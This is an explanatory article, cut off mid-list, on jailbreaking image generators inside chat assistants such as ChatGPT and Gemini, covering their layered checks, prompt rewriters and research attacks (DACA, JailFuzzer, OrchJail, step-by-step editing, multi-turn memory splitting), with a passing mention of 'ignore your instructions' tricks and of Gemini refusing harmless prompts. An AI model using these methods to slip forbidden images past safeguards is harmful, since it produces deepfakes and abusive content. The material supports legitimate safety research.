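# Jailbreaking image generation built into chat assistants

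## What happens between a chat request and a finished picture?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini began as programs that answered in text, but they now make pictures too. A user describes a scene, or uploads a photograph and asks for a change, and a picture appears in the conversation seconds later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, counting ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

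The companies that run these assistants forbid some pictures, and OpenAI's rules, for example, exclude sexual deepfakes of real people, extremist propaganda and instructions for illicit activities. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to produce what its provider's policy forbids. In a text-only assistant, the jailbreak has to get past the model and any filters around it. A request for a picture passes through more components, most of which can stop it, and they do not all work from the same material. A filter that reads one sentence has less information than a model that reads the whole conversation, and neither has access to the finished picture.

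### One request, step by step

Suppose a bakery owner has spent ten minutes planning an open day with an assistant. The conversation already contains the date, the opening hours and the plan to serve cinnamon buns. She uploads a photograph of the shopfront and asks for a poster that looks like a 1950s travel advertisement.

The chat model, the language model that reads the conversation and answers in text, handles the request first. It decides whether to start image generation. It may instead ask the user a question, such as what size a poster should be, or refuse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes the release's risks and safety tests, calls the chat model the "first line of defense" because its safety training allows it to decline to start image generation.

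If the chat model goes ahead, it sends the image generator some text and, in this case, the photograph. In many systems, a language model rewrites the user's words before they reach the generator, for example by expanding "a poster" into a paragraph that includes the date, the buns and the colours.

A prompt-layer check examines the request before the generator draws anything. In the GPT-4o system, OpenAI ran this check with classifiers for text and for images. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here allowed and forbidden. If either kind flags the request, the generator never starts. The bakery's request passes, so the generator draws the picture.

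The finished poster then goes through an image-layer check before the owner sees it. For this check, OpenAI combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material, which every layer blocks, with what it calls a reasoning monitor. The monitor is a model that takes in both text and images, and OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about the company's content policies. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the company trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety rules and used it during development to find ambiguities in those rules.

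A picture that fails the last check still exists, at least briefly, on the company's servers. A generated picture that breaks the provider's policy is called a violative image, whether or not a check then blocks it. The distinction between images generated and images shown affects almost every number in this field, because a generator can produce many violative images while its users see very few.

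OpenAI has kept this arrangement of checks in later releases but replaced some of the parts. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the first layer is called "upstream refusals", and it uses safety classifiers to check the request before it reaches the image model. A single reasoning monitor handles the remaining checks, first on the text and images that go into the generator and then on the picture it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the September 2026 version, describes the upstream layer as policy checks by a language model, along with a combined analysis of uploaded images and text to catch malicious edits. That addition makes sense because a photograph and a sentence that are harmless separately can together request a forbidden edit.

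The two later cards are less clear than the first about which component refuses requests. In 2025 OpenAI named the chat model as that component. In 2026 it describes "safety classifiers" and then "LLM-based policy checks" (LLM is short for large language model). The second phrase could refer either to the chat model or to a separate model that only screens requests. This doesn't show that the chat model has stopped refusing, but a refusal in a 2026 product may come from a dedicated filter, so an observer could be wrong to treat it as evidence of the assistant's own training.

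Some checks run after the user has the picture. For biological risks, OpenAI reviews conversations offline with automated systems and human reviewers, and it suspends some accounts where it finds a pattern of misuse. This kind of review cannot take back a picture, but a person who keeps making attempts may lose their account.

### Separate generators and native ones

In 2023 OpenAI built ChatGPT's drawing feature out of two models. The language model held the conversation, and when a user wanted a picture, it sent text to DALL·E 3, a separate image generator that worked from that text. This is a "tool call", in which the language model writes a structured request to another program and waits for the result. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its comparison of the two systems that, because DALL·E 3 is reached through a tool call, some user prompts never lead to a picture.

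DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add increasing amounts of random noise to pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy copy. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a clean image remains. The text description guides every step. Broad shapes appear across the whole image first, and details follow.

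An autoregressive model works the way a language model writes. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from everything that came before, appends it and repeats. An autoregressive image model does the same with small pieces of a picture. If c stands for the conversation so far and x₁ to xₙ for the pieces, the model gives the whole picture the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

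and it draws by choosing the pieces in that order. Each new piece depends on the conversation and on every piece already in place. Words and picture pieces can also stand in one and the same sequence, which is why a single network can in principle continue either a sentence or an image.

OpenAI moved to this second method in March 2025 with GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. The company describes GPT-4o's image generation as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT". Native image generation here means that the multimodal model behind a chat assistant makes the picture itself, rather than the assistant calling a separate generator.

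How far the integration goes is harder to establish. A sample picture on OpenAI's launch page shows a woman writing on a whiteboard. The text on the board describes modelling text, pixels and sound together with "one big autoregressive transformer" (transformers are the type of network behind today's language models). It lists advantages, including wide world knowledge and a "unified post-training stack", and drawbacks, including the different amounts of information that text and images carry per unit. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a model to refuse, so if one such stage shaped both the writing and the drawing, some refusals might carry over from one to the other. However, this text is part of a demonstration picture and can't be treated as a specification.

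Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, reported outside observers' best guesses at the time about how GPT-4o makes pictures. They suspected that it generates patches of the picture in order, from top left to bottom right, and that a diffusion model then starts from this rough result instead of from random noise. If they were right, the system is both "native" and diffusion-based. GPT-4o would determine what the picture contains, and the diffusion model would refine how it looks.

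Google's image models are similarly built on its general Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model of that name is based on Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The image model accepts up to a million tokens of text and images, and it can output both. This is good evidence that it was developed from a model that can converse, but weaker evidence about the Gemini app, which could still use separate models to talk to the user and to draw.

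### The call that remains

OpenAI's addendum calls image generation native, but it also says that prompt blocking happens after "a call to the 4o image generation tool". The chat model therefore still calls a tool, as it did with DALL·E 3, and this matters a good deal for jailbreaks.

The two descriptions can both be true, because a network can be capable of drawing while the product around it starts the drawing through a formal request with its own input and checks. That would explain how the company can filter a request after the decision to draw but before the drawing starts. The later system cards similarly describe checks that run before a request goes to "the image generation model". OpenAI also sells separately named image models to developers, which suggests that the drawing component can work without a ChatGPT conversation.

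When ChatGPT declines in words to make a picture, either the chat model or a filter in front of the generator has rejected the request. The refusal doesn't show what the generator would have drawn if the request had reached it. The chat model's safety training clearly affects whether it calls the generator, but even when image generation is described as "native", it takes experiments to find out whether that training also affects the resulting picture.

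The call also limits what the prompt-layer check can examine. OpenAI states that its monitor examines all text and image input "provided to the image generation tool". If the tool receives only one paragraph summarizing twenty messages, a check with that scope examines only that paragraph. What the check can catch therefore depends on how much of the conversation the tool receives.

Native generation arguably still makes control easier. Interconnects pointed out that faults were hard to trace when a rewriter and a separate generator worked together. If a user asked for a picture without elephants and got elephants, it was unclear which model had gone wrong, and the same was true of content policy violations. With a single model, developers have only one place to make corrections. This is a reasonable point about how easily developers can repair faults, but it doesn't address how often attackers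 can cause them.

### What native generation added

An image model built into a chat assistant can draw on text and images from earlier in the conversation, so the user doesn't have to put everything into one description. OpenAI gave the example of a video game character who keeps the same appearance while the designer refines the picture over several messages. This makes safety checks harder, because a message such as "now change the background" has no meaning on its own, and a filter that reads only the latest message has very little to judge.

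GPT-4o could also take one or more uploaded images and produce a changed version. OpenAI listed this among the new risks because it allows people to alter photographs in ways that harm those depicted. Part of a request can also arrive as an image, which a filter built for text cannot check.

Photorealism, the third addition, made failures more serious. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that some GPT-4o pictures could pass for photographs. A year later, it wrote that without safeguards, the realism of Images 2.0 would allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, and repeated the warning for version 2.5.

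The model also followed instructions more closely. OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 separate objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. It could also render legible sentences and labelled diagrams, whereas earlier generators tended to garble lettering. The company acknowledged that without controls a picture might therefore include schematics and instructions for making weapons. A check that looks for forbidden scenes may not be suited to a picture that contains a paragraph of text.

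At the same time, OpenAI relaxed its rule on pictures of public figures. With the DALL·E models, it had tried to prevent all such pictures. With GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other policies and an opt-out, to leave room for satire, history and political speech. There is a sensible case for the change, since the old rule also blocked many harmless cartoons. But banning only some pictures of politicians is harder to enforce than banning all of them, because it requires a judgement about each picture. The new rule also gives people who want a forbidden picture more permitted pictures to start from.

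Later releases added more ways to give the generator material and more kinds of output. The "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes features that let users draw a rough sketch inside ChatGPT to guide the final picture and place comments directly on an image. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) reports that version 2.6 can keep reference images, so users need not upload them again, and can produce short animations. These features all have ordinary uses, but each adds material that somebody has to check, and an animation's frames can together show something that no single frame contains.

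### The systems in service in late 2026

OpenAI's current system is Images 2.6, released on November 4, 2026. Three versions came between it and the original GPT-4o generator. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) introduced the first of these under the developer name GPT Image 1.5.

Google uses nicknames for its image models in public and Gemini names in its technical documents, and research papers use either. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes them all as image models built on Gemini. 9to5Google (2026) matched the first three nicknames to their official names, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* gives the official name of the fourth, cheaper model. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that the newest model, Nano Banana 2.1, has replaced Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app. It accepts up to 14 reference images and can use Google's web and image search. Finance.ua's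 *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reports that it is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Nano Banana Pro and 2 Lite are still available, and developers can still use Nano Banana 2.

| Company | Release | Public name | Technical name or base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 4o image generation | GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | ChatGPT Images | GPT Image 1.5 |
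| OpenAI | April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | GPT-Image-2 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Sunburst |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Images 2.6 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst |
| Google | August 2025 | Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Google | November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
| Google | February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
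| Google | July 2026 | Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image |
| Google | October 2026 | Nano Banana 2.1 | built on Gemini 3.6 Flash |

xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok, also has an image model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* compared Google's model in February 2026 with one called Grok Imagine Image Pro. At the pace of the table above, xAI may well have replaced it since.

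The pace of releases makes it hard to know how safe these products are. OpenAI released four new versions in the eleven months to November 2026. A careful study takes months to run and publish, so its results will often describe a model that app users no longer get and checks that the company has since retrained.

### The attacker, and how to count

The attacker who matters most for a consumer product is an ordinary user, who can type messages, upload pictures, look at the results and try again in the same conversation or a new one. This user has no access to the numerical weights that determine the model's behaviour, the scores that the classifiers assign or, usually, the text that finally reaches the generator. Researchers call this a black-box setting. Ordinary users can do less than someone who has downloaded an open model and can alter it, but they need no technical skill, and there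 are hundreds of millions of them.

Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, that end in a harmful output. The two versions can give very different results. If a tester tries to get each of 20 forbidden pictures ten times and succeeds once with each, the attack success rate is 10 percent by attempt but 100 percent by target. Studies also differ on whether a harmful image counts as a success when a check blocks it before the user sees it. Counting it can make sense when the study is testing the generator, but not when it is testing the product as a whole. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted.

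Systems can also over-refuse, meaning they reject requests that the policy allows, such as a history teacher's request for a battle scene. OpenAI tracks both failures. Its "not_unsafe" measure records whether the system avoids output that violates the policy, and "not_overrefuse" records whether it avoids refusing requests that comply. A system that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and fail completely on the second, so a low attack success rate alone does not prove good design.

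Instead of refusing or fully complying, an assistant can answer a risky request with a safe completion, which is a harmless version of what the user asked for. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to do this, so a forbidden request may still produce a picture, but a tamer one than the user wanted. A tester who counts every picture as a successful jailbreak will therefore overstate the danger, and must check what each picture contains to avoid this.

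## Who rewrites the request before it is drawn, and can the rewriting be exploited?

The bakery owner asked for a poster in one sentence, but the generator probably worked from a paragraph she never saw. In the 2023 version of ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote that paragraph and also held the conversation. A language model that rewrites requests for an image generator is called a prompt rewriter. Because its output largely determines the picture, it is a convenient place for a company to apply its policy and a tempting target for anyone trying to get around that policy.

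### Why the extra step exists

Short requests tend to give poor pictures, partly because of how image generators learn. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the research paper on DALL·E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues explain that existing generators often ignored words in a prompt or confused their meaning. They suspected the cause was the captions in the training data, which were noisy and often inaccurate. They trained a separate model to write long, descriptive captions, and a generator trained on these followed prompts much better. Such a generator presumably works best with long descriptions, which few users type.

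According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 rewrote requests before the images were generated, filling in details when a request was vague and applying policy at the same time. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave specific attributes to people whose appearance the user had left open. In some contexts it refused to write a prompt.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 its rules for rewriting image requests as ordinary sentences. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduced the instructions, which told the model to translate descriptions into English, make no pictures of politicians or other public figures, and write varied captions. Unlike a classifier, whose policy is built in through training, a rewriter with written instructions processes the company's rules and the user's request in much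 the same way, as text.

OpenAI tested the complete system on 500 early-trial prompts that it knew were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7 percent of them did. The ChatGPT component refused 33.8 percent, and the image component, which included a classifier for finished pictures, refused 29.0 percent. The remaining prompts, about 36.5 percent, produced pictures without a public figure. Some of these pictures probably lacked one because GPT-4 had removed a name from the prompt, but the test doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of the other safeguards.

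OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could also change the meaning of a request or introduce biases of its own. When the word "Japanese" appeared in a description of an elderly man in a park, the blurred background changed along with the man. In another example, rewriting added two human onlookers, with ages and ethnicities, to a scene about tiny potato kings. OpenAI also tried a second rewriting pass to bring prompts closer to its guidelines on depicting people. On its internal scale, the score rose from 64.0 to 75.3 when GPT-4 did the second pass and to 77.1 with a smaller, specially trained model. But the company launched without a second pass, citing speed, performance and user experience.

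### Gemini's pictures of people

A user who sees only the finished picture will rarely notice an adjustment like this, but Google's became obvious in February 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reported that the Gemini chatbot had drawn racially diverse characters in historical settings where they were inaccurate. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after introducing the feature.

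Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president in charge, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised structural changes and more testing.

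Raghavan did not say whether this tuning worked by rewriting prompts, training the model or both, so the episode doesn't prove that a rewriter failed. It does show the risk of changing requests under a general rule without enough regard for what each one is about. OpenAI had found the opposite fault in its own system, where details in the chat could cause GPT-4 to skip the adjustment meant to vary the people in a picture. Users could trigger either fault without intending an attack, but an attacker looks for the same kinds of gaps deliberately.

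### Where a rewriter can fail

In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) studied OpenAI's rewriter from the outside. They prepared 3,402 prompts by combining 42 base prompts with 27 languages and three openings. They then recorded which requests DALL·E 3 accepted, what the rewritten prompts contained and how long each response took.

The rewriter may follow the user's instructions about its own output, which makes it open to exploitation. The language model receives the company's rules and the user's request as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and the text to be rewritten. Villa and colleagues used this to get the rewriter to output its instructions. Because a model can invent such text, they repeated the extraction and suggested checking the extracted rules against the system's behaviour. The experiment did not itself produce harmful pictures,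 but an attacker who knows the rules can search for requests they narrowly fail to cover, and an attacker who can influence the rewritten text may be able to prevent the model from softening it.

The rewriter may also make explicit a harmful meaning that the user only implied. It adds missing details, and when a request hints at a forbidden scene, the most plausible details may be forbidden ones. The evidence for this is weaker. Of 1,750 requests that DALL·E 3 accepted, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 19 in the user's wording and 11 after rewriting. So DALL·E 3 drew from some rewritten prompts that a separate filter flagged as harmful, but rewriting seems to have reduced the number of flagged prompts overall. The comparison is rough because many of the original requests were in languages that the moderation tool may handle poorly. Villa and colleagues also gave the 100 rewritten prompts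 with the worst toxicity scores to DALL·E 2, whose older filters rejected 23. They did not measure how often the rewriter had added the harmful part.

The image generator can also restore what the rewriter removed. An early version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 sometimes drew recognisable public figures even after GPT-4 had replaced their names with general descriptions. The rest of the description could still identify the person. In response, OpenAI added refusals, extended its blocklist and used a classifier to check finished images for public figures.

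The remaining weakness is that a filter that reads only the user's words can approve a harmless request before the rewriter turns it into something else. Villa and colleagues used response times to work out where DALL·E 3's filters were. The fastest rejection took less than 0.14 seconds from DALL·E 2 and 1.07 seconds from DALL·E 3. Identical requests also sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which is easier to explain if a filter came after a language model whose wording varied. An error message quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?* said that descriptions generated from the user's prompt might contain forbidden text, which fits this explanation.

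DALL·E 3 therefore probably did check the rewritten prompt, and OpenAI says its current monitor does too. This closes the gap if the monitor works as described, but the check still can't examine context that the rewriter left out.

A rewritten prompt can pass every text check and still produce the wrong picture, because the language model and the image generator may interpret it differently. Villa and colleagues found that the language model handled negation correctly but the image generator largely ignored it, so a prompt that ruled out a forbidden subject could still produce it. They attributed the fault to CLIP, a type of network that converts text and pictures into lists of numbers for comparison. In an openly available CLIP model, two sentences with opposite meanings had a similarity of about 96 percent. Image generators built on language models may not share this fault.

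### When the attacker has a rewriter too

Attackers can use language models to rewrite requests before the assistant receives them. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes one such method, the divide-and-conquer attack (DACA). It breaks a forbidden scene into neutral descriptions of its visible parts. No single description states the forbidden meaning, but the generator combines them all into one picture, where a viewer can recognise it. Earlier methods replaced forbidden words with nonsense strings, which filters based on language models could detect as illogical.

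Deng and Chen began with 100 requests that their target systems had rejected, covering violence, gore, crime, discrimination and sexual content. Six language models turned these into 3,600 new prompts. Depending on the language model, between 47 and 77 percent got past DALL·E 3's filters. When the attacker used GPT-4 to rewrite the requests, the rate was 92 percent for crime but only 44 percent for sexual content. In a much smaller test on Midjourney, another commercial generator, 64 percent got through. A dollar bought 28 prompts from GPT-4 or up to 83 from a smaller model.

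DACA is a problem for a rewriter that softens harsh language, because DACA's prompts contain little of it. But Deng and Chen's main figures count prompts that passed the filter, and the resulting pictures may be much tamer than the original request. They also reported re-use rates of up to 98 percent, but they chose the 180 prompts for that test partly because the first pictures had turned out well.

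*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) added feedback to this kind of attack. Its method, JailFuzzer, uses language-model agents that revise a request after seeing how the target responds. "Fuzzing", in software testing, means feeding a program many varied inputs until one makes it fail. Two versions of JailFuzzer got 80 and 82 percent of requests past DALL·E 3's safeguards, after about 15 queries on average. When the researchers reused the successful prompts, 68 to 70 percent still worked.

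*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) later tested DACA and reported far lower success rates, using image classifiers to decide whether the finished pictures were harmful. On DALL·E 3, DACA succeeded about 15 percent of the time on first use and 5 to 9 percent on re-use. The newer study also used different target requests and a different language model, and OpenAI may have changed its filters in between, any of which could have contributed to the drop. Still, the lower rates suggest that many of the "successful" prompts of 2023 did not lead to seriously harmful pictures. None of these rates describes a product in service today, because OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on May 12, 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E*.

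### Agents that chain several image tools

In some newer systems, a language model called the planner divides the request into steps and sends each to a specialised tool. One tool might draw a background, another add an object and a third change its colour. The planner writes the text that each tool receives, so it acts as a rewriter at every step.

*OrchJail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether attackers can exploit this division of work. Each tool may receive a harmless instruction even though the steps together produce a forbidden picture. The planner and the tools may have their own safeguards, but usually no safeguard checks the steps as a whole.

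OrchJail is also a fuzzing method. It records the sequences of tool calls behind earlier successes, and a language model infers which features of a request led the planner to choose them. OrchJail then favours new requests likely to cause similar sequences. Chen and colleagues tested it against three research agents, using the 100 forbidden requests from the DACA study. None of the requests worked in their original form. The table below shows the share of requests for which each method found a successful version within a fixed number of queries.

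| Agent | DACA | JailFuzzer | OrchJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenArtist | 46.8% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CREA | 42.5% | 56.1% | 66.3% |
| LayerCraft | 69.9% | 82.2% | 91.7% |

OrchJail beat JailFuzzer, the best of the earlier methods, by about ten percentage points on each agent. When Chen and colleagues removed the part that learns from tool calls, OrchJail's success rate fell below that of every other reduced version they tried. This supports their claim that the chain of tool calls is itself a vulnerability, although older attacks designed for single generators also worked quite well.

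The researchers then added defences to GenArtist. A filter for unnatural language had no effect on OrchJail's success rate, because its prompts read like ordinary English. A defence that makes several random changes to each prompt and takes a majority vote on the outcomes lowered the rate only slightly, to between 69 and 71 percent. However, neither defence examined the finished picture, where the harmful combination would be visible.

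The success measure is also generous. Chen and colleagues counted a success when the agent did not refuse and a CLIP model scored the picture as similar enough to the text. A picture with the right people and objects can score high even if it leaves out the harmful act. In one of their published examples, OrchJail turns a forbidden request that describes an act of violence into one that mentions only the people and the weapon. They tested no commercial assistant, and they assumed the attacker could read every tool call.

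This last assumption is plausible, because Villa and colleagues found that ChatGPT was sending the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it. OpenAI acknowledged their report. Villa and colleagues recommended keeping rewritten prompts from users and deleting them from the chat model's context once the generator had used them, so that a jailbroken model could not reveal them.

### The rewriter as a defence

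The same study contains the best measurement of how a rewriter can help. Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to score each prompt for 11 kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If v is the list of scores for the user's prompt and v′ the list for the rewritten one, the change in toxicity is

(‖v′‖ − ‖v‖) / ‖v‖ × 100%

where ‖v‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Across 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, toxicity fell by 64 percent on average, and the median fall was 84 percent. The average is lower because the rewriter softened some prompts much less than others.

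These toxicity figures measure the text of a request, so a drop doesn't show that the picture is less harmful by the same amount. Rewriting a request for a photograph of a starving child with broken bones lowered its toxicity by 98 percent. The new version had a gentler tone and added an appeal for empathy, but it still described a malnourished child with visible fractures, so much of what the generator had to draw was the same.

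The protection also varied by language. Prompts in Yiddish produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English prompts, and prompts in Maori 1.4 times as many. Companies usually do most of their safety training in English, and it does not carry over well to languages with little training data, though not every such language produced more harmful pictures. Villa and colleagues suggested translating requests into a well-covered language before the safety checks. They also concluded that rewriting serves both to improve pictures and to act as an implicit filter.

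*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) makes a stronger case for rewriting, although it presents an attack. The attack produces fluent sentences that resemble ordinary creative writing, so word lists and tests for odd language are of little use against it. The paper therefore recommends passing every request through a safety-focused language model that writes a neutral version. Because such a model works on meaning, it could recognise a euphemism that a word filter would miss. But it may also remove what honest users want, such as the fighting in a historian's battle scene, and Gemini's pictures showed how badly an automatic adjustment can distort a legitimate request.

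On this evidence, a rewriter is useful against people who ask bluntly but weak against those whose requests already sound neutral. It should not be the only defence. A filter that misses a harmful request passes it on unchanged, but a rewriter can also make it worse. Neither OpenAI nor Villa and colleagues published a test that ran the same harmful requests with the rewriter on and off and judged the finished pictures. Such a test would show much more directly how much protection rewriting adds.

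### Planning before drawing

In the reasoning modes of 2026, the rewriter also plans. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 can make several images from one prompt. If a user asks it for an infographic about a city's tram network, it might look up the lines, choose what to include and decide on a layout before drawing anything. OpenAI does not specify in its system card whether the generator then receives a finished description, the reasoning itself or both.

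Planning gives a model a better chance to recognise what a request would produce and offer a safe completion instead. But web search brings in text that neither the user nor the company wrote. If a rewriter can mistake a user's text for instructions, a planner might do the same with a web page. OpenAI's published evaluation used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and reported no separate result for material found through search.

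## How can a forbidden picture be assembled over several messages?

A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak that spreads the harmful meaning over several messages. Each message can be harmless on its own, because the user relies on the assistant to combine them. DACA and JailFuzzer instead put the whole forbidden scene into one message, so a filter had at least one chance to check the full request.

### Harmless messages, forbidden picture

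Suppose a company offers a drawing assistant for families, and its rules forbid pictures that make drunk driving look like fun. A user asks for a cartoon bear at the wheel of a convertible. He then asks to add friends in the back seat with bottles of beer. Finally, he asks for the bear to have a beer too and look delighted. A filter that checks each message separately finds a driving bear, animals with beer and a cheerful expression, all of which the rules allow. But the generator works from the whole conversation, or from a picture that already contains the car and the beer, so it produces a picture that makes drunk driving look like fun.

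Whether splitting a request across messages works depends on when the check runs. A filter that runs before the assistant combines the messages never receives the full scene. One that runs afterwards, as OpenAI says its monitor does, may receive the scene in a single sentence, such as one about a bear drinking beer while driving. A check on the generated image covers the bear, the bottle and the steering wheel together.

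Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, express the arrangement as a formula:

picture = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q))))

The input filter checks the user's messages, the memory combines them, the generator draws the picture, and the output filter checks the result. The weakness is that the input filter runs before the messages are combined, so it can miss a forbidden request split across several of them.

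The researchers also estimate how many messages an attacker needs. Let H be the harmfulness of the full request and ω the level at which the filter blocks a message. If the attacker divides the harm evenly over N messages, each one carries H/N, and all of them pass when N is greater than H/ω. With H = 0.9 and ω = 0.25, four messages of 0.225 each are enough.

Zhao and colleagues concede that harm doesn't divide perfectly evenly, especially over a few messages. The harm in the separate messages also doesn't always add up to the harm in the finished picture. Each of the bear's three messages would score close to zero, because the offence lies entirely in the combination. Other requests depend on one element that stays recognisable however the attacker divides the rest. The formula helps explain why splitting can help, but it is a poor guide to how many messages a particular picture would take.

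### Editing a picture step by step

In an early test of the idea, *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) start from a request that an assistant refuses. They ask for a similar but harmless picture, then add, remove or replace small parts until it matches the original request. Each new message describes only the latest change, while the picture keeps the earlier ones.

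The team wrote requests in nine categories, including violence, hate speech and animal abuse, and kept 150 that all four target services refused. They used a language model to help turn these into 1,070 edit sequences, which they entered by hand on the official websites. A sequence succeeded if the assistant did not refuse and at least two of the three annotators found the picture harmful.

| Chat model | Edit sequences that succeeded | Requests that succeeded (sample of 50) |
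|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

The second column of results is higher because it counts by target, and a request apparently counted as a success if any of its edit sequences worked. On the same 50 requests, five older tricks, such as telling the assistant to ignore its instructions, reached 14 percent at most. If the older tricks had only one attempt per request, this comparison overstates Chain-of-Jailbreak's advantage. But single edit sequences succeeded far more than 14 percent of the time, so extra attempts can't explain the whole gap.

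These figures are for an older kind of product. In October 2024 ChatGPT still sent text to DALL·E 3, so "GPT-4o" in the table refers to the chat model, not the image generator. Only 19.3 percent of the test prompts were purely pictorial, and the rest asked for slogans. When the edits changed pictorial elements instead of words or letters, the success rate was 72 percent with GPT-4o and 11 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

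Wang and colleagues then took 50 sequences that had failed and expanded them to between three and five steps. The success rate rose with the number of steps. They attribute this to better-hidden intentions, which is plausible, but results vary randomly between attempts and each longer version was also a new attempt, so some of the gain may have come from trying again.

The researchers think the attack works because safeguards focus on the current message instead of the whole conversation, and on the request instead of the picture it will produce. They propose a defence called Think-Twice Prompting, which adds an instruction telling the model to describe the planned picture and decide whether it is safe before drawing it. They tested it on 40 sequences that had worked on all four services. Asking only for a description stopped at most 3 percent of them on the GPT services and about half on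 the Gemini services. Asking only for a safety decision stopped at least 90 percent on every service, and asking for both stopped 93 to 100 percent.

An attack that worked once may fail the next time by chance, so a defence can look effective when it has done nothing. The test in which the model only had to describe the picture serves as a control for this. On the GPT services, nearly every sequence still worked in that test, so the safety decision seems to have made a real difference. This suggests the models could recognise the forbidden picture but did not check for it unprompted. On the Gemini services, chance may account for part of the improvement. All 40 cases were attacks, so the test can't measure how many harmless requests the same instruction would block.

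Newer studies suggest that the underlying weakness has persisted in image editing. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four editing systems by pairing safe and unsafe pictures with three types of edit request, across 11 categories of risk. It found that the systems systematically treated text differently from pictures. A system that gives too little weight to the uploaded picture would have trouble stopping a harmless-sounding edit that completes a forbidden picture. The study recorded only whether a system allowed or refused each edit, not whether the result was harmful.

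*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) applies the same idea within a single request by dividing the forbidden edit between the words and the picture. As a defence, it proposes that the system reconstruct the combined edit and then judge it. Think-Twice Prompting does much the same for a series of messages. Both defences depend on the model correctly inferring what the parts mean together.

### Hiding the request in the conversation's memory

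Zhao and colleagues named their attack Inception, after the film. It builds up the forbidden meaning in the text of the conversation, so it doesn't need to use pictures to carry that meaning from one step to the next.

Developers usually reach image generators through APIs that don't retain earlier requests, so the researchers built a simulated assistant called VisionFlow to study memory. OpenAI's text moderation tool first checks each message. If the message passes, VisionFlow combines it with the stored conversation and sends the result to Stable Diffusion 3.5, an openly available diffusion model. OpenAI's image moderation tool then checks the picture. If the picture passes, VisionFlow sends it to the user and stores the message. Otherwise, VisionFlow discards the message and reports a failure.

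VisionFlow can use any of three kinds of memory:

- BufferMem keeps the whole conversation and passes all of it to the generator. It loses nothing, but a long conversation fills up with material that no longer matters.
- SummaryMem has a language model condense the conversation after each exchange, and the generator receives the summary. The researchers believe DALL·E 3 worked this way. Details can disappear in the condensing.
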